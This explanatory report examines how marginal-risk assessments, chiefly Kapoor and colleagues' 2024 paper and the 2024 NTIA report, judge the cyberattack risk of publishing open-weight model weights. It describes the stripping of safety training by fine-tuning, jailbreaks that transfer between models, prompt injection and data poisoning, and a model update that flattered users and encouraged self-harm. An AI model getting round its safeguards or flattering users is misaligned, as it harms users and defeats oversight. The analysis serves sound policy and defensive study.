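# Cyberattacks in Marginal-Risk Assessments of Open-Weight AI Models

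## Marginal risk and the basic terms of cyberattack

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and they determine its output for any input. When a developer is about to publish the weights of a capable model, a marginal-risk assessment of cyberattack is meant to establish what attackers will be able to do with them that they could not do before. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline, such as a world without AI or a world with only the models already available.

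If a developer keeps a model closed instead of publishing its weights, outsiders can use it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website or an API (a channel through which other programs send the model requests). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to full publication of weights, training data and code. Most "open source" models fall between these extremes because their developers publish the weights but keep the training data and code private. In 2024, writers generally called open-weight models "open foundation models".

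### What changes when weights are public

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models from closed ones: they are widely accessible, users can modify them freely and run them locally, and developers cannot recall them or monitor their use.

Wide access has practical limits because running a large model still takes hardware and skill. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But skill is only a partial barrier, because one skilled team can strip a model of its safeguards and republish it, and people without that skill can then run the modified model.

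Developers build those safeguards by training a model to refuse certain requests, such as writing ransomware, and by adding filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. Anyone who holds the weights can leave out the filters and remove the refusals by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can at best make removing them laborious. Users also get around closed models' refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service. Tse and colleagues argue that the relevant version of an open-weight model to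 test is the most dangerous one a capable attacker could make from the weights, which may be much more dangerous than the one the developer published.

Local use means that the model runs on the user's own machines. A hospital can keep patient records in the building, and a security team can examine confidential code without sending it to another company. Attackers get the same privacy. A closed model's developer can check who its customers are, look for patterns of misuse and suspend accounts, but a developer cannot do any of this when a model runs locally.

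Open-weight and closed models differ most sharply in whether their developer can recall them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated the closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete a model's files, which hinders casual users, but existing copies keep circulating. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of Mistral AI, which published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

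### The subtraction

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. If an assessor multiplies the two for each possible attack and adds up the results, the sum is the expected harm, and marginal risk becomes a subtraction:

**marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm under the baseline**

A hypothetical example shows how much the second term matters. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 intrusions a year against a country's hospitals, and each success costs $1 million. Without AI, 50 attempts succeed, compared with 98 using the AI models already available and 100 after a developer publishes a new set of weights.

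| Baseline | Expected harm under the baseline | Expected harm with the release | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $50 million | $100 million | $50 million |
| Models already available | $98 million | $100 million | $2 million |

The same release looks negligible in one row and serious in the other, but both sums are correct. AI as a whole contributes $50 million, and this one publication contributes $2 million. Which figure should guide a decision is disputed. The absolute risk, meaning the total risk from all sources after the release, is $100 million either way. A small marginal risk can therefore accompany a large absolute risk, and NTIA cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

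Small additions can also accumulate. If 25 successive releases each added $2 million, the total would rise from $50 million to $100 million, but an assessor who compared each release only with the previous one would never see an increase of more than $2 million. Bengio et al. and Tse et al. both warn of this effect.

The first term should be estimated as carefully as the second, because it includes the effect of defenders using the new weights. If hospital security staff used them to cut the number of successful intrusions to 90, expected harm would be $90 million, and the marginal risk relative to the models already available would be minus $8 million.

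Published studies sometimes use different baselines, so their figures are not interchangeable. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models threats ranging from phishing to espionage. Its baseline assumes no significant use of AI, and its marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully. This corresponds to the $50 million in the hospital example.

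Leaving out the baseline altogether causes bigger problems. Kapoor's group discuss a 2023 MIT study on biological weapons in an article that accompanies their paper and has the same title, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). The MIT researchers showed that people could extract dangerous information from an open-weight model and concluded that avoiding the spread of weights appeared necessary, but they had not checked what the same people could find on the internet. When RAND and OpenAI ran studies with that comparison, participants with language models did not do significantly better than those with the internet alone.

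A comparison with closed models also depends on the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag at 4 to 7 months for cyber tasks. An open-weight model that matches earlier closed models may add no new ability, but it makes that ability available without monitoring.

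### From a flaw to a patch

Here, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. The US standards agency NIST defines the word more broadly in its glossary, including weaknesses in an organisation's procedures. For example, a program that many hospitals use to open scanned images might reserve memory based on the size recorded in each image file, without checking that the size is correct. If the recorded size is too small, the program writes past the end of the reserved memory.

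The flaw may remain in the program for years. Finding it is called vulnerability discovery. A researcher might find it by reading the code or by fuzzing, which means automatically running the program on many unusual inputs, here malformed images, and watching for crashes. AI models can now do this kind of work. Bengio and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that helped identify a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. Like the flaw in this example, it was a memory corruption vulnerability.

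At this point the researcher has only a crash. An exploit is a working method that uses the vulnerability to make a system do what the attacker wants. In this case it would be an image file built so that the surplus data lands in exactly the right part of memory and the program starts carrying out the attacker's instructions. Building an exploit takes further skill, and many crashes never lead to one. Until the program's maker learns of the flaw, it is called a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to repair it.

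An honest finder discloses the flaw privately, to the maker or to a go-between such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has handled such reports since 1988. In the sequence CERT/CC describes, the maker then confirms the report, ranks it against others, and develops and tests a remedy. The parties tell the public about the flaw and the remedy only afterwards because, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD*, knowledge of a vulnerability can increase attackers' advantage if the people running the software have no way to deal with it.

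The usual remedy is a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. It protects only the systems on which it is installed. NIST's guide to patching lists identifying, prioritising, acquiring, installing and verifying patches as separate tasks, and notes that business managers and security staff often disagree about the value of the work. A hospital that cannot take its scanners out of service for an afternoon may stay exposed for months. Meanwhile, attackers can learn about the vulnerability from the public notice. Bengio and colleagues report that state-linked groups have used AI to analyse vulnerabilities already disclosed, so a model can help an attacker without discovering new ones.

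### From an exploit to an attack

Even a reliable exploit only breaks into one program on one machine. The attacker must also choose a target, get someone to open the file that carries the exploit, move from that machine to more valuable ones, keep that access, and steal or destroy something. Security specialists call this sequence the attack chain. A model that excels at one step may fail at the next, so testers also use a cyber range, a simulated computer network where they can try a multi-step attack. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that most evaluations still tested isolated skills.

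Malware is software written to harm, spy on or take over a computer. It usually enters late in the chain. An intruder who has used the image flaw to get in might install ransomware, which keeps the patient records encrypted until the hospital pays. But malware can also get in without a vulnerability, as when an employee opens a fake invoice and runs the attachment. Kapoor and colleagues therefore treat the writing of malware as a separate risk that needs its own analysis, and they complain that discussions of "cyber risk" often lump such threats together. A finding that open weights add little to vulnerability discovery does not show how much they add to the risk from malware.

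Malware also shows why monitoring matters. Researchers have found experimental malware that requests code from an AI service while running, in order to evade antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues consider such malware easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account. An attacker running an open-weight model on their own server would have no account for a provider to suspend.

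### Offence and defence

Anything that helps an attacker find the image flaw also helps the program's maker find it. The offence-defence balance describes whether a change in technology helps attackers or defenders more, and it determines whether the subtraction above gives a positive or negative result.

Attackers have an advantage because they need only one effective vulnerability, while defenders must guard against all of them. Kapoor and colleagues describe this as a natural asymmetry. Defenders benefit because one patch can close a hole on every machine that installs it. They also layer their protections, so a hole in one doesn't necessarily expose what the next one protects.

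A flaw-finding tool that is available to everyone need not benefit attackers and defenders equally. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws and the tool finds 60 of them. The program's maker runs it first and patches all 60. If an attacker's run finds the same 60, those flaws are useless against updated machines, but each is a possible way into any machine whose owner has not installed the patches. If each run instead finds its own random 60, the attacker can expect to find 24 of the 40 flaws the maker missed, and one may be enough for an attack. The result depends heavily on who searches first, how much the searches overlap and how quickly people install patches.

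### How the question reached governments

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation among the abilities that could make a general-purpose model a serious security risk. It also stated that people could remove the safeguards from published weights, and it gave the Commerce Department, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits. A later order rescinded it on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), after both NTIA and Kapoor's group had published their assessments.

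## The 2024 academic analysis of automated vulnerability discovery

Kapoor and colleagues released their paper on February 27, 2024, the week after NTIA asked the public for comments on open-weight models. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led a group of 25 authors from 16 organisations, including universities, civil society groups and companies that publish or host open-weight models, such as Meta and Hugging Face. In July 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) presented a revised version, *Position: On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

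In late 2023, some of the 2024 paper's authors wrote a policy brief and summarised it in a newsletter post, AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* In the post, they said the evidence for several supposed risks of open-weight models, including cyber risk, was overstated. The 2024 paper set out a procedure for checking such claims. Its authors thought researchers disagreed about open-weight models largely because each had analysed a different part of the problem under different assumptions.

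### The six steps

The procedure comes from threat modelling, in which security engineers work out who might attack a system, by what means, and what would stop them. Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who assesses a particular misuse of open-weight models to complete six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the misuse, describe how someone would carry it out, and say who that someone is, because a lone hacker and a state agency have different methods and resources.
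2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open-weight models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe the technical and legal protections already in place, such as spam filters or criminal penalties.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open-weight models add to the existing risk, given the existing defences. The comparison can be with the world as it stands or with another baseline, such as offering the same model only through an API. In that case the assessor has to examine how well the API's safeguards work, and cannot take it for granted that a closed model is safer.
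5. **Ease of defence.** Anticipate how defenders will respond to the added risk, including by using the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the assessment takes for granted about future models, costs, attackers and defences.

Steps 2 and 3 describe the baseline, and steps 4 and 5 describe how a release would change it. The result is a judgement in words, with no estimates of probabilities or losses and no threshold that separates a low marginal risk from a considerable one.

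### The cybersecurity example

The authors work through the steps for two misuses, starting with automated vulnerability discovery. They define the threat as the use of tools that search for software flaws automatically, and they list individual hackers, small groups and state-sponsored attackers as possible users. They reach one conclusion for all three, although they note that the existing risk depends heavily on an attacker's resources.

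Under existing risk, the 2024 analysis points out that sophisticated attackers already automate vulnerability discovery. Fuzzers have long found flaws in software, and Metasploit, a free framework for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses), can also help. The analysis also cites a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE, which includes many that use closed models or other machine learning to find vulnerabilities. The comparison with older tools is loose, since neither fuzzers nor Metasploit can read code and explain what is wrong with it.

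The entry on existing defences begins with layered protection, or defence in depth. Defenders can also run discovery tools on their own software before attackers do and patch what they find, if they have the resources. Companies can encourage outsiders to report flaws to them by paying bug bounties. The authors think these payments tilt the balance towards defence "to some extent".

For the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, the analysis reported no known evidence that malicious users had successfully automated vulnerability discovery with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web were advertising AI tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether those tools ran on open-weight models.

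They then compared open-weight models with closed ones. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, but separating malicious requests from legitimate ones is difficult because programmers routinely look for vulnerabilities. They illustrated this with a small demonstration in the paper's appendix, using a function with a recently reported flaw from Zephyr, an operating system for small devices. The function copies a message to another part of memory without checking that the message will fit, much like the flaw in the hospital's image viewer. They gave the code to ChatGPT and to Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and asked what security vulnerabilities it had. Both models spotted the problem. A Zephyr maintainer and an intruder could have typed the same question, and OpenAI could not have told from the question which of them was asking.

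The demonstration provides little evidence of how well either model could discover vulnerabilities. The authors chose one short function they knew was faulty, whereas a real search covers a whole program whose faults are unknown.

On ease of defence, they expect language models to join the defender's toolkit as earlier tools did. They cite work from 2023 in which researchers used language models to help OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing tool, test more of a program's code. Models could also monitor running systems for signs of an attack. Their other example is VirusTotal, a Google service that uses models to explain what a malicious file does, though that helps more against malware than against the discovery of flaws. They argue more generally that defenders gain more than attackers from analysing signals at machine speed, because defenders have better access to their own systems. This argument is persuasive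 for a company's internal logs but weaker for open-source software, where an attacker can read the same code as the maintainer.

### The verdict and its assumptions

The authors concluded from these entries that "the current marginal risk of open foundation models is low". They called the analysis preliminary and added that several defences against the marginal risk were available, including AI. In the sixth step, they named three assumptions behind the analysis.

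They assumed, first, that defenders will continue to have better access than attackers to the best discovery tools, including tools built on open-weight models. Publishing a model gives both sides the same weights, so any advantage has to come from something else, such as an earlier start, more computing power or private knowledge of the code. In 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders an earlier start by providing its Claude Mythos Preview model first to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could begin securing important systems before models of similar ability became widely available.

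The second assumption is that defenders will invest in using these tools to improve their security practices, but many may not. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes "trailing-edge organizations", companies that rely on old software, understaff their security teams and struggle to follow best practice.

The third assumption is that the offence-defence balance will not change dramatically as models improve. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because critics of open release fear just such a change. By 2026 the US National Academies expected advances in AI to favour attackers in the near term.

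All three assumptions concern the future, although the verdict is about the "current" risk. When they announced the paper, Kapoor and colleagues warned that evidence of minimal marginal risk today does not prove that risks will not arise later, as the underlying assumptions change.

### Why altered images came out differently

The second worked example was non-consensual intimate imagery, sexually explicit pictures made by altering photographs of a real person. Here the same steps led to the conclusion that open-weight models posed considerable marginal risk and that plausible defences seemed hard.

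| Step | Automated vulnerability discovery | Altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups and states look for software flaws | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have fuzzers and Metasploit | Photoshop and face-swapping tools came first; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences | Layered protection, patching, bug bounties | Social media platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
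| Evidence of marginal risk | No known malicious use of open-weight models | Vast numbers of images, and several incidents with clear harm |
| Ease of defence | AI helps defenders, who know their own systems | Many of the models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
| Assumptions | Defenders keep better access and invest; the balance holds | People will go on misusing models that are already public |
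| Verdict | Low | Considerable |

The existing-risk entries do not explain the difference, because in both cases people were doing the harm with older tools well before open-weight models appeared. The existence of such tools is therefore not enough to make a marginal risk low.

The two cases differ at the fourth step. Photoshop takes skill, whereas a user who fine-tunes an open-weight image model on pictures of one person can pass the resulting model to people with no skill. The authors could also point to real victims. The comparison with closed models differed too. The developer of a closed image model can enforce guardrails against sexual images of real people because the request usually shows what the user wants, whereas a question about flaws in code does not.

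The two cases differ further at the fifth step. A software company can use a model to find a flaw and then remove it, but the target of an altered image has nothing comparable to a patch. The authors considered some measures feasible, such as action against people who distribute models tailored to this purpose, but these limit the spread of the images without making anyone harder to target.

### How the authors scored an earlier warning

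Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to earlier studies that discussed openness, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and marked each step as clearly addressed, partly addressed or absent. They found six of the seven analyses incomplete. The exception was David Thiel and colleagues' 2023 study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. Thiel's team found that photorealistic material of this kind still made up less than 1% of the total on the forums they studied, traced most of it to one family of open-weight image models, and examined the weaknesses of several defences. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but does not by itself show that open-weight models have increased the risk.

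Kapoor's group used *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) as its example for cyber risk. Seger's group, led by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, at least not at first. Kapoor's group gave the paper partial credit for three steps (the threat, existing defences and ease of defence) and none for the other three (existing risk, evidence of marginal risk, and uncertainty). They objected that Seger's group had described malware only in broad terms, without identifying the attackers or saying how common such attacks already were. They also objected that it had not compared open-weight models with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards a user had bypassed.

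These criticisms largely hold. The paper surveys many risks and covers cyberattacks in one paragraph. In it, Seger and colleagues report early demonstrations of language models helping to write malware, and warn that more varied malware could evade detection systems designed for human-written programs. They do not estimate how much open weights would add to this risk.

The partial credit for defences seems generous. Kapoor's group gave it for a discussion of bug bounties, but in the cited passage, Seger's group mainly propose rewards for people who find failures in AI models, and mention bounties for ordinary software as a precedent. But the scoring also omits a point relevant to vulnerability discovery. Seger's group estimated that running the largest Llama 2 model cost between 0.2 and 6 cents for a 750-word prompt, and noted that an attacker might need to find only one critical vulnerability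 to disrupt critical infrastructure, so serious harm may not require a large computing budget.

They urged caution mainly about future models. They accepted that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far, and that existing models arguably fell short of the threshold for the most extreme risks. But they recommended assuming that the next generation might cross it. Developers often discover a model's abilities only after deployment, and nobody can withdraw published weights. Before releasing weights, they wrote, developers should assess how others might fine-tune the model for misuse and consider alternatives such as staged release or controlled access for researchers.

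Seger's group also addressed the offence-defence balance, using five factors from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

- how likely attackers and defenders are to obtain the knowledge without publication;
- how well each side can absorb and apply it;
- how many more people publication would bring to the search for solutions;
- whether effective solutions exist;
- how hard it is to spread those solutions to everyone who needs them.

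By this reasoning, openness about ordinary software tends to help defenders, because attackers would probably find the flaws anyway and patches are fairly easy to make and distribute. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively expected publication to help attackers in the case of advanced AI models, because researchers do not understand well how the models work, fixes are rarely complete, and users may not install them.

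Much of this argument concerns flaws and dangerous abilities in the AI models themselves, which is what Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind, so it contradicts Kapoor and colleagues less than it appears to. When an attacker uses a model to find a hole in a web browser, the hole is an ordinary software flaw that the browser's maker can still patch. One observation by Seger's group applies to both cases: even with traditional open-source software, the developers and users who depend on it fail more often than not to install patches and updates.

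Both groups can be right, because Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of finding software flaws with the open-weight models of early 2024, while Seger and colleagues worried about malware and other attacks using more capable successors.

### From missing evidence to low risk

Kapoor and colleagues treated the marginal risk as not shown when Seger's group offered no evidence that open-weight models had added to cyber risk. But when they found no evidence of malicious use themselves, they reported that the marginal risk was low. That conclusion is stronger, and the missing evidence alone cannot support it.

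A lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence that none is occurring when outsiders would be more likely to notice it. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that attackers are using open-weight models to find flaws, and that outsiders would learn of it only 20% of the time. Hearing no reports should lower the estimate from 50% to about 44%. If outsiders would learn of it 99% of the time, the estimate should fall to about 1%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the two worked examples differ. Altered images cause harm by circulating, so victims and journalists see them. An attacker who runs a model on a private server leaves no record with a provider, and investigators of a break-in may identify the flaw without learning how the intruder found it.

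The paper's introduction offers a better argument than one from silence. It explains that marginal risk is low where earlier waves of digital technology already provide evidence, and it gives vulnerability discovery as the example. Attackers and defenders have both had automated tools for decades, and software has survived. On this reading, the verdict is an argument by analogy. It holds as long as language models resemble the earlier tools in what they can do and who benefits, which is why the third assumption matters so much.

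*Hacking with AI*, a February 2024 report by DFRLab, a research laboratory at the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, drew a more guarded conclusion from similar evidence. It reported that there was not yet evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help. But it called for continued attention to the question, partly because people discover some of a model's abilities only over time, including after release.

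Later work with open-weight models supports this. According to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, researchers reported in April 2026 that they had found 10 previously unknown flaws in Google's Chrome browser using a mid-tier open-weight model and software they built to coordinate several AI agents. The researchers were not attackers, so the result does not overturn the 2024 entry on malicious use. But it shows that open-weight models could by then support serious vulnerability discovery, and that the software around a model, which anyone can improve after the weights are public, can be an important part of the method.

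The verdict also doesn't cover malware, phishing (which the authors treated as a separate misuse), or whether a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) treats exploiting a flaw as a separate ability.

### Replies and admitted limits

Readers raised some of these objections in comments on the authors' announcement of the paper in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. One wrote that victims of AI-assisted fraud would hardly agree that the risk was low, and pointed to reports by Microsoft and OpenAI on state-linked hackers. The authors answered that "marginal" describes a comparison and does not mean the risk is small, and they agreed that the risk needs proactive assessment. They repeated the cybersecurity comparison with fuzzers, which had mainly strengthened defence because defenders could use them too, and added that getting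 the same result from open-weight models would "obviously" take investment. They thus restated the second assumption as something people have to bring about, and they did not address the state-linked hackers.

In another exchange, a reader asked why the authors had not credited a 2023 phishing study with evidence of marginal risk, when it had shown that language models could help scale up phishing attacks. They replied that the study had not shown that the emails could get past existing defences, or that open-weight models were worse than closed ones. They had initially expected closed models to be easier to safeguard, but had changed their minds. The text of a good phishing email is harmless because the danger is in the link or attachment, and a model that refused to write persuasive personal emails would also refuse marketers' requests.

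The reader was only partly convinced, because a company that runs a closed model can review all of a customer's requests and compare them with other customers' behaviour. Another reader noted that OpenAI had published an account of disrupting state-affiliated hackers who used its service, which suggests that providers can catch some misuse after the fact. Providers might likewise notice an account that searches for vulnerabilities in the software of dozens of unrelated organisations, though a single question about one function would reveal nothing. Kapoor and colleagues had written only that it was unclear whether monitoring would reliably identify such uses. Even imperfect monitoring is an advantage over local use, which the provider can't monitor.

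The authors acknowledge three limits to the procedure. It cannot settle whether to release a model, because it provides no way to weigh the marginal benefits against the marginal risk or to measure what society loses if the developer keeps the weights private. It covers only known kinds of misuse, so it misses dangers nobody has thought of. It can show where developers and others need to coordinate, as with image-model developers and social media platforms, but it cannot make them do so.

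A month after the paper appeared, 21 researchers, including 16 of its authors, presented its findings to NTIA in a comment published by Stanford HAI (2024). They repeated that the marginal risk from automated vulnerability discovery was low, and attributed this partly to the value of AI for defence. They wrote that the available evidence was too limited for a decisive recommendation on the risks of open-weight models, and that any substantive requirements on developers should rest on substantial empirical evidence. They also asked NTIA to direct government agencies to carry out their own marginal-risk assessments.

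## The 2024 NTIA report on open model weights

NTIA, the agency to which Kapoor and colleagues had sent their findings, published its own assessment, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA is part of the Commerce Department and advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Executive Order 14110 required it to describe the risks and also to recommend a policy, which the academics had avoided doing. It based its findings largely on 332 written comments and two public events.

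The order also defined the report's subject, a "dual-use foundation model", as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and is good at tasks that seriously threaten security, or could easily be modified to be. NTIA recognised that size is a poor guide to ability. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, fell outside the definition even though it beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

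### Three comparisons in one definition

In NTIA's *Background* chapter, marginal risk means the additional risk that public weights introduce compared with closed models or with other technologies. NTIA then set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal:

1. It is greater when the weights are public than when the model is closed.
2. It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to meet the definition.
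3. Future releases would add it to the risk from open-weight models that people can already download.

The third condition matters most for decisions about restricting weights, because a restriction cannot recall models that are already public.

A risk has to meet all three conditions to count as marginal, so a release must be compared with the most dangerous existing alternative. In the hospital example, a release looked $50 million worse than a world without AI but only $2 million worse than a world with the models already available. Only the $2 million would be marginal under NTIA's definition. The same conditions apply to benefits.

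More than a dozen commenters had asked for a marginal comparison, including Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Some had a commercial interest in the result. Meta, which publishes open-weight models, wanted the comparison to cover both closed models and older technologies. The software company Databricks argued that the benefits justified releasing the weights of even the most advanced models.

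NTIA conceded that the evidence available in 2024 could hardly show which risks met all three conditions. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their results provide a baseline for the next release but do not measure how much risk it will add. Evidence that would justify a restriction might therefore appear only after the dangerous model had been released.

### The attacks NTIA described

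In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA began its discussion of cyberattacks by noting that modifying a released model takes far fewer resources than training a new one. It thought modification might also be more practical than bypassing a closed model's safeguards. It cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 without reducing the model's performance.

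Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with harmful requests but doesn't improve its hacking ability. To improve that, an attacker would have to fine-tune the model on examples of cyber operations. NTIA expected such fine-tuning to help mainly groups that attack often enough to have plenty of training data and somewhere to experiment, which suggests states and established criminal gangs more than beginners.

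NTIA then listed ways to use such a model, starting with social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving an attacker access. Open-weight models could write phishing emails automatically or clone a voice for a fraudulent phone call.

The second was automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation. NTIA was concerned that open-weight models could increase the volume of attacks until law enforcement could no longer respond effectively. But its technical evidence came from closed models. It cited a February 2024 paper by Fang and colleagues, who reported that some closed models could break into websites without human feedback, for example by SQL injection (inserting database commands through a field on a web page). Under NTIA's first condition, an open-weight model with the same abilities adds marginal risk only if the closed model's safeguards would have stopped the attacker.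 The paper is better evidence of what open-weight models might do later.

NTIA also quoted a more cautious January 2024 forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC expected vulnerability discovery and exploitation to keep relying on human expertise in the near term, so any help from AI would go to already capable attackers. It saw a realistic possibility that shortages of expertise, equipment, time and money would matter less as better models spread.

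NTIA also suggested that attackers could use open-weight models to generate malware, including viruses, ransomware and Trojans (which are disguised as ordinary programs). It gave one real case, involving Llama 2.

The last group consisted of attacks on other AI models. An attacker might poison a model's training data, hide instructions in text the model will read, or extract private information it learned in training. Open weights help attackers, who can experiment on a private copy and then try the successful methods on similar closed models. NTIA noted that a technique for bypassing Llama 2's refusals also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. This risk depends more clearly on public weights than phishing does, since any capable chatbot can write an email.

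NTIA also said that a company may accidentally introduce vulnerabilities when it builds an open-weight model into its software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had told NTIA that developers can guard against such flaws by building in protections from the start. NTIA considered these flaws easier to prevent than deliberate attacks, because the company using the model does not want them.

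### Tracing the Llama 2 example

NTIA wrote in the main text of its report that Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers download employees' login credentials. In a footnote, it wrote with more certainty that the model "has already helped" them design tools for this purpose. Both passages are based on a ZDNET article by Ray, *Cybercriminals are using Meta's Llama 2 AI, according to CrowdStrike* (2024), which summarised a report by the security company CrowdStrike.

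CrowdStrike's original account, in its 2024 Global Threat Report, is weaker than either version. In the second half of 2023, the criminal group Scattered Spider attacked a North American financial company. The group used a script in PowerShell, a Microsoft tool for automating administrative tasks, to download the permanent ID of every user in Entra ID, the Microsoft service that managed the company's logins. The IDs were useful because the group already had a backdoor in Entra ID that let it log in as any user whose ID it held. Ray's article called the IDs "login credentials", although they are not passwords, and NTIA repeated the phrase.

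The evidence for Llama 2 was the script's layout. Each command had one comment before it and a new line after it, which CrowdStrike found matched the output of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. CrowdStrike also thought the script resembled the output of models such as ChatGPT. The company concluded that the group had "likely relied on an LLM", but did not say that the model was definitely Llama 2. A human programmer could have laid out the script the same way.

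The same report contains firmer evidence about a closed model. Another group, Indrik Spider, visited ChatGPT while finding its way around a victim's Microsoft cloud account in February 2023, according to logs from the attack. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work on attackers, said in CRN's *5 Big Things To Know From CrowdStrike's 2024 Threat Report* that the company had seen attackers experiment with AI for scripts like the one that collected the IDs, but not for writing malware or developing exploits. NTIA's only real case of AI-assisted malware therefore probably did not involve malware.

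Even if Llama 2 did write the script, its marginal contribution was probably small, since a closed chatbot could have produced something similar. The case is therefore poor evidence of harm. The main advantage of using an open-weight model would have been that no provider had a record of its use. CrowdStrike rarely observed attackers using generative AI in 2023, but it warned that it was likely missing some cases, partly because AI-written material may show no sign of its origin. The shortage of stronger cases is therefore only modest evidence of safety.

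### Reasons for doubt

NTIA gave three reasons to doubt that open weights would change much. Hacking tools and exploits had been spreading to attackers with fewer resources for years, so AI models might only continue an existing trend. Closed models that could detect vulnerabilities were available online for free, as was Metasploit, the penetration-testing framework that Kapoor and colleagues had also named. And hackers might not want to spend time and money rebuilding methods that already worked.

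NTIA cited Kapoor and colleagues' paper for the second and third reasons. The two assessments therefore do not independently support each other on these points, even though they come from a university group and a government agency.

The reasons also differ in strength. Continuing an existing trend can still do harm, since each new tool may bring in attackers who could not use the previous one. The availability of closed models is a good argument when those models will answer an attacker's question, as ChatGPT did with the faulty Zephyr function, but a weaker one when the provider would notice and suspend the account. Hackers' reluctance to switch depends on how much effort switching takes and how much they gain from it. In early 2024 an attacker had to work to get useful code from a mediocre model, but a model that can carry out much of an attack by itself would offer far more for the effort.

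NTIA thought the risk probably varied with the method of attack and the attacker's existing abilities. It suggested that open weights might give attackers the most additional help with social engineering and phishing in the near term. It based this on the NCSC's forecast, which compared kinds of attack for AI in general and so does not show that open-weight models would help a phisher more than closed ones. Kapoor's group had argued that closed models are hard to safeguard against use in phishing, because a good phishing email looks like ordinary correspondence. If that is right, AI as a whole might help attackers most with phishing, while public weights might add little to that help.

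### What defenders stood to gain

NTIA described several ways open weights could help defenders. A security team can keep confidential data in-house, adapt the model to a narrow task, and shrink it by quantization, storing the weights as less precise numbers so that the model costs less to run.

NTIA's example of a specialised model was Security-BERT, which detects threats to internet-connected devices while preserving privacy. NTIA acknowledged in a footnote that Security-BERT is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model. This weakens the example, because NTIA's second condition excludes benefits that smaller models provide equally well.

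Realistic testing was another benefit. In adversary emulation, a friendly team attacks an organisation using a particular enemy's known methods. If advanced foreign hackers adopt AI models with offensive abilities, the testers need lawful access to comparable models, or their simulated attacks will be out of date.

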